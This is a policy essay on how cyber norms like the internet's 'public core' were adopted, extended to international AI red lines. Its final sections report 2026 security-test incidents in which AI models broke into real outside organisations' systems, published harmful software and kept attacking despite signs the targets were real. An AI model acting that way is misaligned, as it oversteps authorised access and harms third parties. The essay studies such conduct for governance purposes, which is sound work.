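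But France had its own reasons to include these subjects. According to *Cyberspace trust and security* (2018), by the French cybersecurity agency ANSSI, an official from the agency spoke about the limits of hacking back at the Internet Governance Forum on the morning of the launch. The French government also wrote in its question-and-answer sheet that private offensive activity "must be prohibited" and that security by default should become the norm for digital products. On these subjects, the commission may have influenced France, France may have influenced the commission, or both may have responded to the same debate.

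### Three proposals from other bodies

Two think tanks set up the Global Commission on Internet Governance in 2014 under Carl Bildt. Its 2016 report called for a "social compact" on digital privacy and security between citizens, governments, companies and engineers, but no government organised one. The report also called for the internet's core to be spared from cyber weapons, and this proposal was more successful when others put it forward. The GCSC's founders wanted to continue the earlier commission's work, and Bildt became one of their advisers.

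In February 2017 Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, proposed a Digital Geneva Convention, a treaty in which governments would promise not to attack technology companies, the private sector or critical infrastructure. They would also report software flaws to the makers instead of hoarding or exploiting them, and limit their development of cyber weapons. An independent organisation would investigate attacks and publish evidence about who was responsible. No state took the plan into formal negotiations. Western governments mostly opposed any new treaty, and Russia wanted one with different content. The following year, more than 30 companies signed the Cybersecurity Tech Accord, a set of commitments that bound only the companies.

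The Carnegie Endowment's proposal of March 2017 was much more modest. Leaders of the G20, the group of large economies, would commit their states not to conduct or knowingly support activity that intentionally manipulates the integrity of financial institutions' data and algorithms. The states would also help one another when such manipulation occurred. The proposal covered the integrity of data but not its confidentiality, so it did not rule out spying on banks.

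The G20 took up the problem but not the proposed rule. In the same month, its finance ministers warned that the malicious use of digital technology could endanger financial stability. They promised to promote resilience and asked the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators, to survey existing rules. Their statement came out shortly before Carnegie published its paper, so it was not a reply to the finished text. The July summit is a better test, and there the G20 leaders repeated the concern and welcomed the survey but did not promise to leave financial data alone.

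Both 2021 UN reports later listed financial services as an example of critical infrastructure. Norm 13(f) therefore protects banks about as much as it protects the internet's technical infrastructure, although the UN experts did not adopt Carnegie's specific rule on data.

### Which explanations fit the cases?

Carnegie's proposal was well drafted in four ways. It covered a single, easily named object, prohibited an effect instead of a tool, did not restrict espionage, and included a sentence that states could copy. The public core norm has the same four features, but governments took it up much more. The four features together are therefore not enough to get a norm adopted, and there are further exceptions to each one.

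A clear object may help a proposal get attention, but the contrast between botnets, which are easy to name, and cyber hygiene, which is a loose set of habits, suggests that clarity does not decide adoption. A name can also count against a proposal. *The (im)possibilities of addressing election interference and the public core* reports that when states commented on the first UN draft in 2020, China objected to including concepts without global consensus, citing "public core" as an example. Britain was "concerned about the concept" but fully supported protecting the internet's general availability. Governments accepted much of the substance after the Dutch dropped the name.

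A norm that prohibits an effect should be easier to accept than one that prohibits a tool, because agencies can keep their tools. The failure of the botnet norm and of Microsoft's limits on cyber weapons fits this explanation. But supporters of the Paris Call agreed to work against the proliferation of malicious tools, and one of the 2015 UN norms has the same aim. States seem willing to endorse rules about tools when they think of those rules as applying to others.

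Explaining adoption by carve-outs has a similar problem, because the commission also wrote them into the botnet and tampering norms. The election norm has no exception for small or targeted operations, yet it did about as well at the UN as the public core norm. One could argue that its narrow subject served as a carve-out, because it did not cover propaganda or stolen emails. Carve-outs may well be necessary for a rule that restrains intelligence agencies, but they were not enough to get the botnet norm adopted.

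Ready-made text probably affects the wording that states choose more than the subjects they take up. The French drafters had six months to copy the GCSC's election norm but wrote their own principle. Ready-made text may still have mattered for the internet's core, because the GCSC offered a single sentence that a diplomat could paste into a draft, while the Bildt commission's appeal was part of a long report.

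The best predictor of whether the UN adopted a proposal is whether it fit a norm that states had already agreed on. Proposals to protect the internet's infrastructure, elections and finance were all placed under norm 13(f), on critical infrastructure. The proposal on tampering fit the norm on supply chains, and the one on software flaws fit the norm on reporting vulnerabilities. The proposals on botnets and cyber hygiene did not clearly fit any agreed norm, and neither of the UN's 2021 reports provides for them in its section on norms.

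The GCSC had proposed no norm on health care, but the United Nations working group still singled out medical facilities for protection under the existing norms, citing the COVID-19 pandemic. States could therefore use the existing norms to address any subject they considered urgent. Outside the UN, a proposal's fit with those norms matters less. The Paris Call covers hacking back, which none of the 11 norms mentions, and the EU did not need a UN norm to legislate on cyber hygiene.

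Every proposal also needed a sponsoring state at the UN, partly by definition, since only governments can negotiate there. The Netherlands put forward both the core and the election norms, but no state put forward Microsoft's treaty. Sponsorship was not always enough. According to Kastelic, none of the new norms that Russia, Iran and China proposed in the talks of 2021 to 2025 won consensus.

Timing is a poor explanation for why states adopted some proposals and not others. The GCSC published the public core norm when no UN group was meeting, but Microsoft and Carnegie had made their proposals only months earlier and could have used the same gap. The 2016 US election and the pandemic help explain why governments wanted to discuss elections and hospitals, but they explain less well why governments accepted one rule and not another.

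How much governments would have to give up fits the table better than any of these seven explanations. The hygiene and product security norms cost companies money but don't restrict intelligence agencies. A presumption that governments disclose software flaws would limit agencies' use of undisclosed flaws, which they rely on every week. The public core norm does restrain agencies, but its threshold permits most of what they are known to do, and few governments would gain from breaking the internet they depend on.

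Carnegie's norm is also evidence against this explanation, because most governments had little to gain from corrupting bank records but still would not promise to refrain. This is possibly because the question reached the G20 mainly through finance ministers, who can commission a survey of regulations but do not command cyber forces.

### Did the commission matter?

A sceptic could credit the GCSC's best-known success to the Netherlands, which had the idea, paid part of the commission's costs and later put the norm before the UN. Even the commission's own members described its origins differently. The chairs called the commission a "civil society initiative" in their introductory letter to the final report. A month later, the commissioner Joseph Nye wrote in *Eight norms for stability in cyberspace* (The Strategist, 2019) that the Dutch government had originally convened it.

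The commission could have supplied ideas or wording that states then used, or it could have spread a position that a government already held. To tell these apart, it would help to have drafts that show who introduced a phrase, evidence of support from governments with no ties to the Dutch or the commission, and cases where governments changed their position after hearing from the commissioners.

The texts suggest that the commission wrote some of the wording that states later used. The word "substantially" is not in the Dutch draft of 2016, but it appears in the commission's norm and in the Paris Call. The commission also wrote the long definition of the core that Russia later attached to its own paper. The clearest evidence is the election norm, because the commission wrote in 2018 that actors "should not" disrupt election infrastructure and changed this to "must not" in its final report.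 The Netherlands proposed the "must not" version to the UN, almost certainly copying it from the final report. The commission was not the first to raise election interference, since the G7 had expressed concern about it in 2017.

The evidence that the commission wrote the UN's wording on the internet is weaker. Participants in the Dutch ministry's 2016 workshop were already discussing "general availability and integrity", and the final UN phrase leaves out both "public core" and "substantially", so Dutch diplomats could have written it without the commission. The commission did not claim the wording when the first UN group finished in March 2021. Its statement, *UN Open Ended Working Group adopts final report by consensus* (The Hague Centre for Strategic Studies, 2021), mentions only the commission's comments and submissions.

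There is little evidence from governments without ties to the commission. France and the Netherlands were its partners, and one commissioner was a member of the European Parliament. Brazil and Germany, which supported including the public core in the UN draft, did not fund the commission, but each had a national on it. Ecuador had no commissioner and was not a listed funder, yet it proposed an election norm in nearly the commission's words. This is the best example of a government using the commission's text on its merits, although Ecuador's diplomats may have taken the words from the Dutch comments.

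A project description on the Paris Call website names the commission as the most notable source of proposals on the core. This praise is also weaker evidence than it seems, because the project's leader, The Hague Centre for Strategic Studies, ran the commission's secretariat.

No government is known to have dropped its opposition because of the commission. Britain had one commissioner and China had two, but both governments still objected to the term "public core" in 2020. Drafts of the Paris Call, or interviews with the officials who negotiated it, might provide more evidence. The evidence so far suggests that the commission wrote the threshold, the definition and the election wording, but promoted the main idea rather than originating it. It probably made a difference in Paris and Brussels, where it already had supporters. At the UN, the Dutch might have achieved about the same result without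 it.

### What eleven cases can show

The eight GCSC norms and the three comparison proposals are a small part of the field. In 2019 the commission was working on a tool to analyse about 150 draft norms from various organisations, co-chair Latha Reddy said at a session summarised in Digital Watch's *Global commission on stability of the cyberspace, towards a cyber stability framework*. The eleven discussed here are equal to about 7 per cent of that number.

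The eleven proposals are not a random sample either. Eight have the same author and backers, so they are not independent tests. The other three are well-known proposals from prominent organisations, so the sample leaves out ideas that failed without attracting attention. Seven explanations, each present or absent, can combine in 128 ways, far more than eleven cases can distinguish. Some of the classifications are debatable, such as whether the election norm contains a carve-out, and knowing the outcome makes it easy to find the expected feature in a proposal.

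Carnegie's proposal is enough to refute the idea that states will adopt any well-drafted norm. But no number of cases chosen this way could prove that states adopt a norm because it places little burden on them or has a good sponsor.

### Lessons for drafters and campaigners

With those limits in mind, the cases suggest some practical advice:

1. Find a government that will put the text forward. The Netherlands did this for the public core and election norms, while Microsoft's treaty had no sponsor and never reached a negotiation.
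2. In a forum that needs consensus, attach the proposal to a rule that states already accept. The internet's infrastructure entered the UN experts' report under norm 13(f), but botnets had no obvious norm to go under.
3. Be willing to give up the name. The Dutch got much of their substance into that report only after they stopped insisting on "public core".
4. Decide which clause would change behaviour, and defend that one. The UN experts accepted a procedure for handling software flaws and left out the presumption of disclosure.
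5. Take the proposal to officials who control the conduct in question. Carnegie wanted a promise of restraint from G20 leaders, and the finance ministers' track produced a survey of regulations.
6. Keep working after publication. The Bildt commission's appeal to spare the internet's core got little response until the GCSC turned a similar idea into one sentence and spent two years promoting it.
7. Do not mistake a duty to protect for a promise of restraint. The EU put cyber hygiene and product security into law without limiting what any intelligence agency may do.

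## AI red-line proposals and what governments have done with them

In September 2025, a campaign backed by Nobel laureates and former heads of state asked governments to agree on international red lines for AI by the end of 2026. By 5 December 2026, they had not done so. Governments have banned some uses of AI, and many have declared that humans must stay in control of it. But most of these bans and declarations do not match the red lines that scientists and campaigners proposed, and several are older than the proposals.

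### The Beijing list of 2024

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) bring together senior scientists from China and the West to discuss extreme risks from AI. At a meeting in Beijing in March 2024, the participants agreed on IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence*. They included Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize. The statement has five red lines:

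- **Replication and improvement.** No system should be able to reproduce or upgrade itself unless people expressly agree to it and help. Building a new system of similar or greater ability counts too.
- **Power seeking.** No system should act to increase its own power and influence unduly.
- **Weapons.** No system should make it substantially easier to design weapons of mass destruction.
- **Cyberattacks.** No system should be able to carry out, on its own, attacks that cause serious financial losses or similar harm.
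- **Deception.** No system should be able to keep misleading its designers or regulators about whether it might cross the other lines.

Each red line describes what an AI system should not do, but the duties fall on governments and developers. Governments would register the largest models and training runs in their countries. An international audit would check each country's rules, and access to global markets would depend on passing it. Developers would have to demonstrate that their systems will not cross the lines. The public core norm came with no comparable requirements for registration, audits or demonstrations of compliance.

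On the second day the scientists presented the list to senior Chinese officials, who "expressed enthusiasm", according to *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*, an announcement by the research group FAR.AI. This is the supporters' account of a private meeting, and even if it is accurate, the officials only spoke favourably of the proposal.

Later dialogues paid more attention to enforcement. In Venice in September 2024, the scientists called AI safety a "global public good", the phrase Broeders had used for the core of the internet. They asked states to prepare jointly for AI emergencies and to require strong evidence of safety for models above agreed thresholds. IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world* lists the July 2025 meeting in Shanghai as the next in the series. That meeting dealt with AI systems that do not follow human intentions,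 and its participants asked for red lines specific enough for outsiders to verify.

### The Global Call of 2025

Maria Ressa, a journalist and Nobel peace laureate, announced a much larger initiative at the UN on 22 September 2025, according to the campaign's launch press release (Global Call for AI Red Lines, 2025). Two nonprofits, CeSIA and The Future Society, manage the campaign. More than 300 prominent people and 90 organisations have now signed the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*. The signatories include 11 former heads of state and ministers, and several scientists from the Beijing dialogue. Senior staff at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed as individuals, and the Chinese developer Z.ai signed as a company.

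The Call asks governments for "clear and verifiable red lines" with robust enforcement, and leaves what they should forbid to talks between scientists and diplomats. The organisers wrote about losing "meaningful human control" because they believed that most of the former leaders and organisations would have refused to sign a text centred on human extinction.

The campaign's website does offer ten examples of possible red lines. Six concern what people do with AI:

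- letting it decide on launching nuclear weapons;
- using weapons that kill without meaningful human control;
- social scoring and mass surveillance;
- passing off an AI system as a human;
- producing child sexual abuse material or manipulating minors;
- manipulating whole populations with superhuman powers of persuasion.

The other four concern the systems themselves. They would prohibit the uncontrolled release of AI agents that can disrupt critical infrastructure, systems that help build weapons of mass destruction, systems that replicate or significantly improve themselves without authorisation, and systems that nobody can shut down immediately if they escape control. The campaign credits the rule on replication to Chinese and American scientists, and cites the Beijing statement elsewhere. It takes the shutdown rule from the Universal Guidelines for AI, a 2018 civil society text. Borrowing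 between unofficial proposals is therefore well documented, but borrowing in most of the government texts below is not.

The campaign wants the red lines enforced through a binding treaty, national regulators that license advanced systems and punish violations, and an international body, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, that verifies compliance. It suggested that states could endorse some initial red lines at the AI summit in India in February 2026 and define them at a UN meeting in Geneva in July. By the end of the year, they would start work on a General Assembly resolution or issue a joint ministerial statement launching treaty talks.

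The campaign's own account of its progress lists a workshop in Delhi but no endorsement by the states at the summit. The campaign also reports that the same six areas of risk came up "independently" at every workshop. However, it organised the workshops and had already published examples in most of those areas, which weakens this as evidence of agreement. The campaign counts US Vice President JD Vance among the leaders who have supported binding international guardrails, although the Trump administration had refused to sign a non-binding summit declaration on AI in February 2025.

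### The commission on military AI

The Hague Centre for Strategic Studies, which helped run the GCSC, also provides the secretariat for the Global Commission on Responsible AI in the Military Domain. The Dutch government announced this commission in February 2023, at a summit on military AI in The Hague. Its chair is Yun Byung-se, a former South Korean foreign minister. The commission published its main report, *Responsible by Design*, in September 2025, the same month as the Global Call.

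The central recommendation, which is also the title, is that governments and armed forces should build legal and ethical requirements into a military AI system from the first design decisions and keep applying them through testing and use, with people remaining accountable for what the system does. This is mainly advice on using military AI responsibly, so it only partly overlaps with the red-line proposals.

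It is difficult to show that states have taken up the commission's advice. The Netherlands and South Korea had already sponsored a General Assembly resolution on military AI in 2024, before the report came out. At the first summit in the series after the report, held in Spain in February 2026, Reuters reported that only 35 of the 85 countries present signed the declaration, and that the United States and China did not. About 60 countries, including the United States, had endorsed the previous summit's text. Worsening relations between governments probably explain the drop better than anything the commission wrote, but there is no sign that the report brought in new supporters. As with the public core, Dutch support does not show that the commission persuaded a state, because the Dutch government started the project.

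### What governments have done

The table uses the same six levels of adoption as before. The last column separates documented links from those that observers might only assume.

| Government action | Level of adoption | Link to an unofficial proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Seoul ministerial statement, May 2024 | Restatement of some risks, no prohibition | Similar wording to the Beijing list, copying unproven |
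| US and China on nuclear weapons, November 2024 | Restatement | Assumed |
| EU AI Act's prohibited practices, 2024 | Codification, for certain uses | Civil society asked for bans in 2021, effect unproven |
| AI norms proposed in the UN cyber talks, 2024 | None, because no consensus | None documented |
| Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, September 2026 | Endorsement of human control, no prohibition | Assumed |
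| Paris declaration on AI, November 2026 | Endorsement of evaluation and safety standards | Shared supporters, but no citation of the Global Call |
| US accord with companies, September 2026 | None for red lines | None documented |
| US bills, 2026 | None yet, codification if passed | Assumed |

The Seoul statement is the closest match in wording. Two months after the Beijing dialogue, ministers from 27 countries and the EU met in South Korea and agreed to work on thresholds for severe AI risks. The risks they listed included AI systems that replicate "without explicit human approval or permission". The Beijing scientists had written "without explicit human approval and assistance". The ministers may have read the scientists' text, but nothing public shows that they did, and safety researchers had been testing models for this ability since 2023. The scientists had asked for a prohibition,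 while the ministers only identified a risk. China did not join the statement.

### Nuclear weapons

In November 2024 Xi Jinping publicly agreed with Joe Biden that AI should not control nuclear weapons, as *Promising signals on AI governance from China* recounts. The Global Call cites this as proof that rivals can agree on red lines. The agreement is good evidence that they can agree on this particular red line, although the two presidents set up no way to check compliance.

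The agreement between Presidents Biden and Xi that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons is poor evidence that unofficial proposals work. None of the five Beijing red lines covers nuclear launch. The United States, Britain and France had already promised in 2022 to keep humans in control of these decisions, and in May 2024 an American official publicly asked China and Russia to do the same. Chinese and American scholars had also discussed the subject in Track II talks, which may have helped, but the influence of private conversations is hard to trace. The nuclear red line that the Global Call for AI Red Lines gives as an example is broader than the presidents' agreement, because it also covers critical command-and-control decisions.

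### The EU's prohibited practices

The EU's AI Act of 2024 contains the strongest prohibitions so far. Since February 2025 it has banned several uses of AI, including social scoring, harmful manipulation, predicting crimes from a person's profile alone, and most emotion recognition at work or school. A company that violates the bans can be fined up to €35 million or 7 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

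The European Commission proposed the first of these bans in April 2021, before the Beijing statement and the Global Call, so the bans cannot have come from either. About sixty civil society groups had publicly asked the Commission in January 2021 to put red lines in the law, and they may have influenced it. But the Commission's own expert group had recommended a ban on mass scoring in 2019, so the Commission may already have been willing to propose bans. Brando Benifei, one of the two MEPs who steered the Act through the Parliament, signed the Global Call after the law was written, whereas Schaake had put the GCSC's existing norm into a bill.

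The Act also does little about the dangers on the Beijing list. It requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks, such as loss of control, but does not ban self-replicating or power-seeking systems. It does not apply to systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes. The EU has written some of the campaign's examples on surveillance and manipulation into law, mainly as restraints on companies, police and public authorities.

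### The AI norms proposed in the UN cyber talks

In 2024, two governments proposed norms on AI in the second OEWG. Kastelic records that the group's chair had invited members to suggest specific new norms before the seventh session. At that session, South Africa asked for a norm "to protect against AI-powered cyber operations and attacks on AI systems". At the ninth session, Bangladesh proposed that states ensure that AI built into digital systems on their territory is "transparent and accountable, not biased".

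Neither proposal is a red line in the sense of the Beijing statement. South Africa named a danger but did not say who should refrain from doing what. Bangladesh described a quality that systems should have, and its proposal would not have stopped anyone from building a dangerous but transparent system. Neither proposal won consensus or appears in the group's final report. There is no documented link between either one and an unofficial proposal, and South Africa spoke a few days before the scientists met in Beijing.

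### The declarations of 2026

The campaign hoped that the red lines would be defined at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a UN meeting that the General Assembly had created a month before the campaign began. Governments, companies, academics and civil society met there for two days in July 2026 (Global Issues, *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of ‘catastrophic harm’*, 2026). They did not settle the matter, since in September the UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, was still asking for agreed international red lines (Stanciuc, *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI*, 2026). He also wanted independent verification (Arete News, *U.N. rights chief pushes AI ‘red lines’*, 2026). Türk speaks for a UN office, not a state, so his speech does not count as adoption by states.

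Two weeks later the leaders of Norway and Finland published a joint statement with other governments. The version in *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) has signatories from 20 countries and the European Commission. The countries include Germany, Canada, Singapore, Kenya and South Africa. South Africa never signed the 2018 Paris Call. A day later, Stanciuc counted 21 countries and noted that the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India were missing (*Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, 2026).

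The signatories want mandatory testing before companies release advanced models. They also ask UN members to "explore creating" an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states "when capability thresholds are crossed". The campaign had asked for a similar body, but this one would convene states after a threshold was crossed, whereas a red line is meant to prevent the crossing. The statement welcomes "recently launched initiatives" without naming any, so a link to the Global Call is an assumption.

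The Paris declaration that Macron hosted in November has a clearer connection to the campaign's supporters. Bengio and Nicolas Miailhe, who had signed the Global Call, also signed the declaration for civil society groups, according to the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026). But the declaration cites the Norwegian and Finnish statement, not the Global Call, among the recent efforts it builds on. Five of the six governments on the Canadian list had already signed that statement, which suggests the same coalition was signing again.

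The signatories promised a common framework for evaluating advanced models, including for loss of control, and agreed to publish the non-sensitive findings. According to Stanciuc, they also promised shutdown mechanisms. That promise is close to the campaign's shutdown rule but weaker, because the rule would ban systems that lack such a mechanism. CeSIA found the declaration toothless, but it also helps manage the Global Call.

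Governments found it easier to agree on protecting children. The National's *UAE joins French AI safety declaration to protect children* (2026) reported that dozens of countries signed a separate French-led declaration on AI and children in the same week. Child safety is one of the campaign's examples, but it was a popular cause well before the campaign adopted it.

Autonomous weapons have a much longer history, but in September 2026 ministers at a forum in New York were still asking for treaty negotiations to begin, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Government leaders call for treaty negotiations on autonomous weapons* (2026). The institute co-sponsored the forum with six governments, the International Committee of the Red Cross and others. This shows that unofficial groups and governments cooperated, but not who persuaded whom.

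### The United States

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which companies signed with President Trump in September 2026, is voluntary. Reuters reported in December that six companies had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. These commitments cover how companies manage risk and do not rule out any capability.

A bill in Congress by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, according to Reason magazine. The Future of Life Institute had organised a public appeal for a ban on superintelligence in October 2025, so the bill's ban could plausibly have come from outside government, but no document establishes that it did. In November Casar gave priority to a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI, which is close to the first of the Beijing red lines.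 Transformer reported in December that three other proposals would let the government block dangerous models. Neither the bill nor these proposals are law.

The US government has also resisted red lines that a company set for itself. Anthropic's $200 million contract with the Department of War ruled out using the company's AI for fully autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance. According to the Global Call's website, Anthropic refused to lift those limits in early 2026. Both subjects are among the campaign's ten examples of red lines.

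### Where the deadline stands

UN Secretary-General António Guterres effectively confirmed on 23 November that governments would miss the campaign's deadline. At the close of an AI safety summit in Barbados, he asked them to begin discussing a framework for managing AI risks, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) and Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026) report that he gave them a year to develop it, which would be late 2027. A framework for managing risks need not contain any prohibitions.

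The summit's text, the Bridgetown Call to Action, mainly asks for investment in AI capacity in poorer countries. Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, said participants had also urged support for an initiative to keep the most advanced models under human control. A Finnish minister said the summit had heeded the September statement, according to Telecompaper's *UN Special Summit on AI Safety*. The minister may be right, but the statement was Finland's own initiative.

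Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026) reports that 135 leaders raised concerns about AI at the General Assembly's high-level week in 2026, compared with three in 2017. The campaign may have contributed to this increased attention, but so did recent break-ins to real computer networks by AI systems, which the September statement gives as a reason for acting.

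Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so someone else will have to press governments for the framework. *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026) describes the choice of his successor as critical for AI governance. Rotenberg also signed the Global Call.

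## Applying the cyber lessons to AI red lines

Any government that takes up Guterres's request will need wording, and the published AI red lines provide less of it than the public core norm did. The norm and its commentary specify five basic points about who must refrain from what, and each of the AI red lines leaves out some of them.

### Three red lines and five questions

Two of the red lines in the table come from the scientists' 2024 statement in Beijing. The third comes from the World Economic Forum's *AI red lines* (2025), an article by the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell and eight other members of the forum's council on AI.

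| Question | Public core norm | Replication (IDAIS) | Cyberattacks (IDAIS) | Break-ins (World Economic Forum) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whom does it bind? | States and non-state actors | "No AI system" | "No AI system" | AI systems |
| What does it forbid? | Damage to the core's general availability or integrity | Being able to copy or improve itself | Being able to carry out harmful attacks autonomously | Unauthorised access to computers |
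| At what threshold? | "Substantially" | None | "Serious financial losses or equivalent harm" | None |
| With what intent? | "Intentionally", or "knowingly" for allowing others | Silent | Silent | Silent |
| What stays permitted? | Operations with no substantial impact on the general population | Anything with explicit human approval and assistance | Attacks that people direct, and minor ones | Authorised access |

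All three AI red lines describe what a system must not do, but governments cannot sanction or shame a system. IDAIS puts the burden of proof on developers in a separate passage, so a diplomat who copied only the red line would leave that burden out. A later statement by the same scientists, in Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, comes closer to a usable clause, under which developers "must demonstrate to domestic authorities" that their systems will not cross the lines. It still leaves open whether a military laboratory counts as a developer.

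*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) sorts prohibitions by whether they target a capability, a use or an outcome. Enforcing a capability prohibition requires testing systems in advance, while a use prohibition requires policing what people do, and an outcome prohibition requires incident reports and liability. The public core norm prohibits an outcome, but the words "able to" make the two Beijing lines prohibitions on capabilities, so a system could violate them without harming anyone. The scientists had a good reason to prohibit capabilities, since a penalty is little use once a system has spread beyond anyone's control.

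But a model's ability depends on its access as well as its skill. A model on a sealed computer cannot copy itself anywhere, but the same model might be able to if its operator let it run commands and read its own files. The Beijing statement does not specify how much access a tester should assume.

It also sets no threshold for "improve". Experts at a closed meeting in London in December 2025, recorded in The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* (2026), pointed out that AI systems already help to train other AI systems, so any limit would look arbitrary. Companies have tried to set numerical thresholds for self-improvement, but these differ. *AI Red Lines*, a research agenda from CeSIA, quotes two. One of OpenAI's tests is whether AI produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, and keeps this up for several months.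 Anthropic's is whether effective training compute grows as much in one year as it did in two average years between 2018 and early 2024. If the baselines were comparable, a laboratory moving at three times the normal speed would meet Anthropic's test but not this OpenAI test.

The exception for human approval is broad because the Beijing text does not specify whose approval counts. A lone engineer could give it, or a criminal who had downloaded the model. A government could approve every step of a crash programme in self-improving AI without crossing the red line. The requirement for human "assistance" is stricter because it rules out a system that improves itself without help, even if its owners have agreed. The example in the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* requires only "explicit human authorization", so a single authorization might cover the whole programme.

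The Beijing line on cyberattacks has a similar gap. It covers only attacks that a system carries out autonomously, so an intelligence agency can keep a very destructive tool if an officer directs it. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* would prohibit the "uncontrolled release" of agents that can disrupt critical infrastructure, which leaves a government free to build such agents and keep them to itself. Its website now gives more specific examples, such as agents that find and exploit software flaws systematically faster than defenders can fix them. Under that definition, the same agent could be prohibited one year and allowed the next, depending on how quickly companies install updates.

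Russell and his co-authors want red lines to be clear, universal and obviously unacceptable to cross. They concede that some of their examples do not meet these criteria. Their line against physical attacks on humans has a possible exception for lawful military use, which is realistic but hard to reconcile with universality.

Specialists disagree on whether safeguards can make a dangerous capability acceptable. Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, defined red lines as capabilities that are unacceptable "regardless of mitigations", while noting that no definition is universally accepted. At the 2024 Seoul summit, companies promised to identify risks that would be intolerable "unless adequately mitigated". *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) takes a third position, that crossing some thresholds calls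 for more risk management but not necessarily a halt. A treaty that used the term "red line" without defining it would leave its signatories with different obligations.

### Redrafting the cyberattack red line

The cyberattack line is the easiest of the three to redraft, because it already mentions harm. Here is one possible version, with invented numbers:

> No state or AI developer should run an AI system, or knowingly allow others to run one, when it knows or should know that the system may attack other people's computers without a human approving the target. This rule applies to attacks that cut off an essential service to at least 10,000 people or cause losses of at least $10 million. It does not apply to tests that the computers' owners have agreed to.

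Applying the red line to states as well as developers would lose the most support. The EU's AI Act has a military exemption, and *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance* finds comparable exemptions across its sample. If the red line left states out, more governments would sign, but it wouldn't cover some of the best-equipped attackers. Neither version directly binds a criminal who downloads a model, though a government that knew about the criminal and did nothing would be in breach.

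The phrase "other people's computers" avoids the dispute over what counts as critical infrastructure. Its breadth would worry intelligence agencies less than one might expect, because copying files does not cut off a service. But stolen designs can easily be worth more than $10 million, so the agencies would probably ask to limit "losses" to stolen money and repair costs. Companies that lose trade secrets would object.

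The redraft's biggest concession is that it prohibits an outcome, whereas the original prohibited an ability. A developer could build a system capable of shutting down a country's banks and would still comply until the system actually did so. Governments would find this much easier to accept because it would not end any research programme, but it gives up most of the prevention that the Beijing scientists wanted. Anyone mainly worried about a single irreversible disaster should keep the words "able to", even though fewer governments would sign.

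Numbers make it possible to prove a breach, but they also reveal how much harm is allowed. Suppose a system steals $40,000 from each of 240 firms, for a total of $9.6 million, which is below the $10 million limit. Ten more thefts would bring the total to $10 million, but the drafters would also have to decide whether 250 thefts count as one attack or 250 small ones. These numbers would become outdated slowly, though, because $10 million is a serious loss however capable AI becomes.

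The redraft replaces the public core norm's "intentionally" with "knows or should know". It therefore covers careless developers, although the original norm deliberately left out careless engineers. Companies would resist being blamed for accidents. Governments would have less to fear from what others do on their territory, because the redraft still requires that they know about it.

Finally, the exception for human-approved operations lets armed forces keep using AI in cyber operations, and without it few countries with strong cyber forces would sign. But approval could become a formality. Experts at the London meeting warned of people "rubber-stamping" what military systems propose. An officer who approved 500 targets in an hour, at about seven seconds each, would satisfy the wording. A minimum review time would fix this, but speed is a large part of why armed forces want AI.

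### Testing the line on the 2026 incidents

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) provides a real case for testing these texts. In July the company disclosed that its Claude models had entered the systems of three outside organisations during security tests. It reported a fourth incident in September. Each test required a model to break into a fictional target and retrieve hidden information. The instructions described the exercise as a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. Neither Anthropic nor the outside company that built the tests had noticed. In one incident a model got into a database of real records, and in another a model published harmful software that 15 outside systems ran.

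The World Economic Forum's line is the easiest to apply. The models crossed it every time, because they had no permission to enter those systems. They probably did not cross the line in the *Global Call* example, because nobody had released them and the incidents did not show that the models could disrupt critical infrastructure.

The Beijing line is harder to apply. The models worked alone for roughly 10 to 34 hours per run, but Anthropic reported no serious financial losses. The models may still have crossed the line, because it concerns what a system is able to do. If they could have caused such losses, they were over the line before they reached any real computer. Developers run these tests partly to find out whether a model has such abilities, so they may not learn that a system is prohibited until they have built it.

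The redraft would not cover the incidents either, unless the losses were far larger than anything Anthropic has described. This is a drawback of the $10 million threshold. A separate duty to report smaller incidents would cover them without treating each one as a breach.

### Who intended what?

If the redraft had kept the word "intentionally", it would hardly have applied to anyone involved, because Anthropic and its partner meant the models to attack a fictional target, not to harm real organisations. "Knowingly allow" would not have applied either, because neither company knew about the open connection, and there is no sign that any government did.

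In July, Anthropic attributed the models' conduct mainly to a false belief that they were in a simulation, and called the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. In September, it wrote that it should not have made such strong claims based only on the models' written reasoning. By then, its researchers had rerun the models from points in the original records, changing the evidence they saw to test whether they behaved differently.

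The results varied by model:

- Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation. Clearer signs that it was not made little difference to its actions, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.
- Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise. It attacked much less often when the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack.
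- An internal research model stopped once it concluded that its target was real. In most reruns it carried on, so the original outcome may have been lucky.

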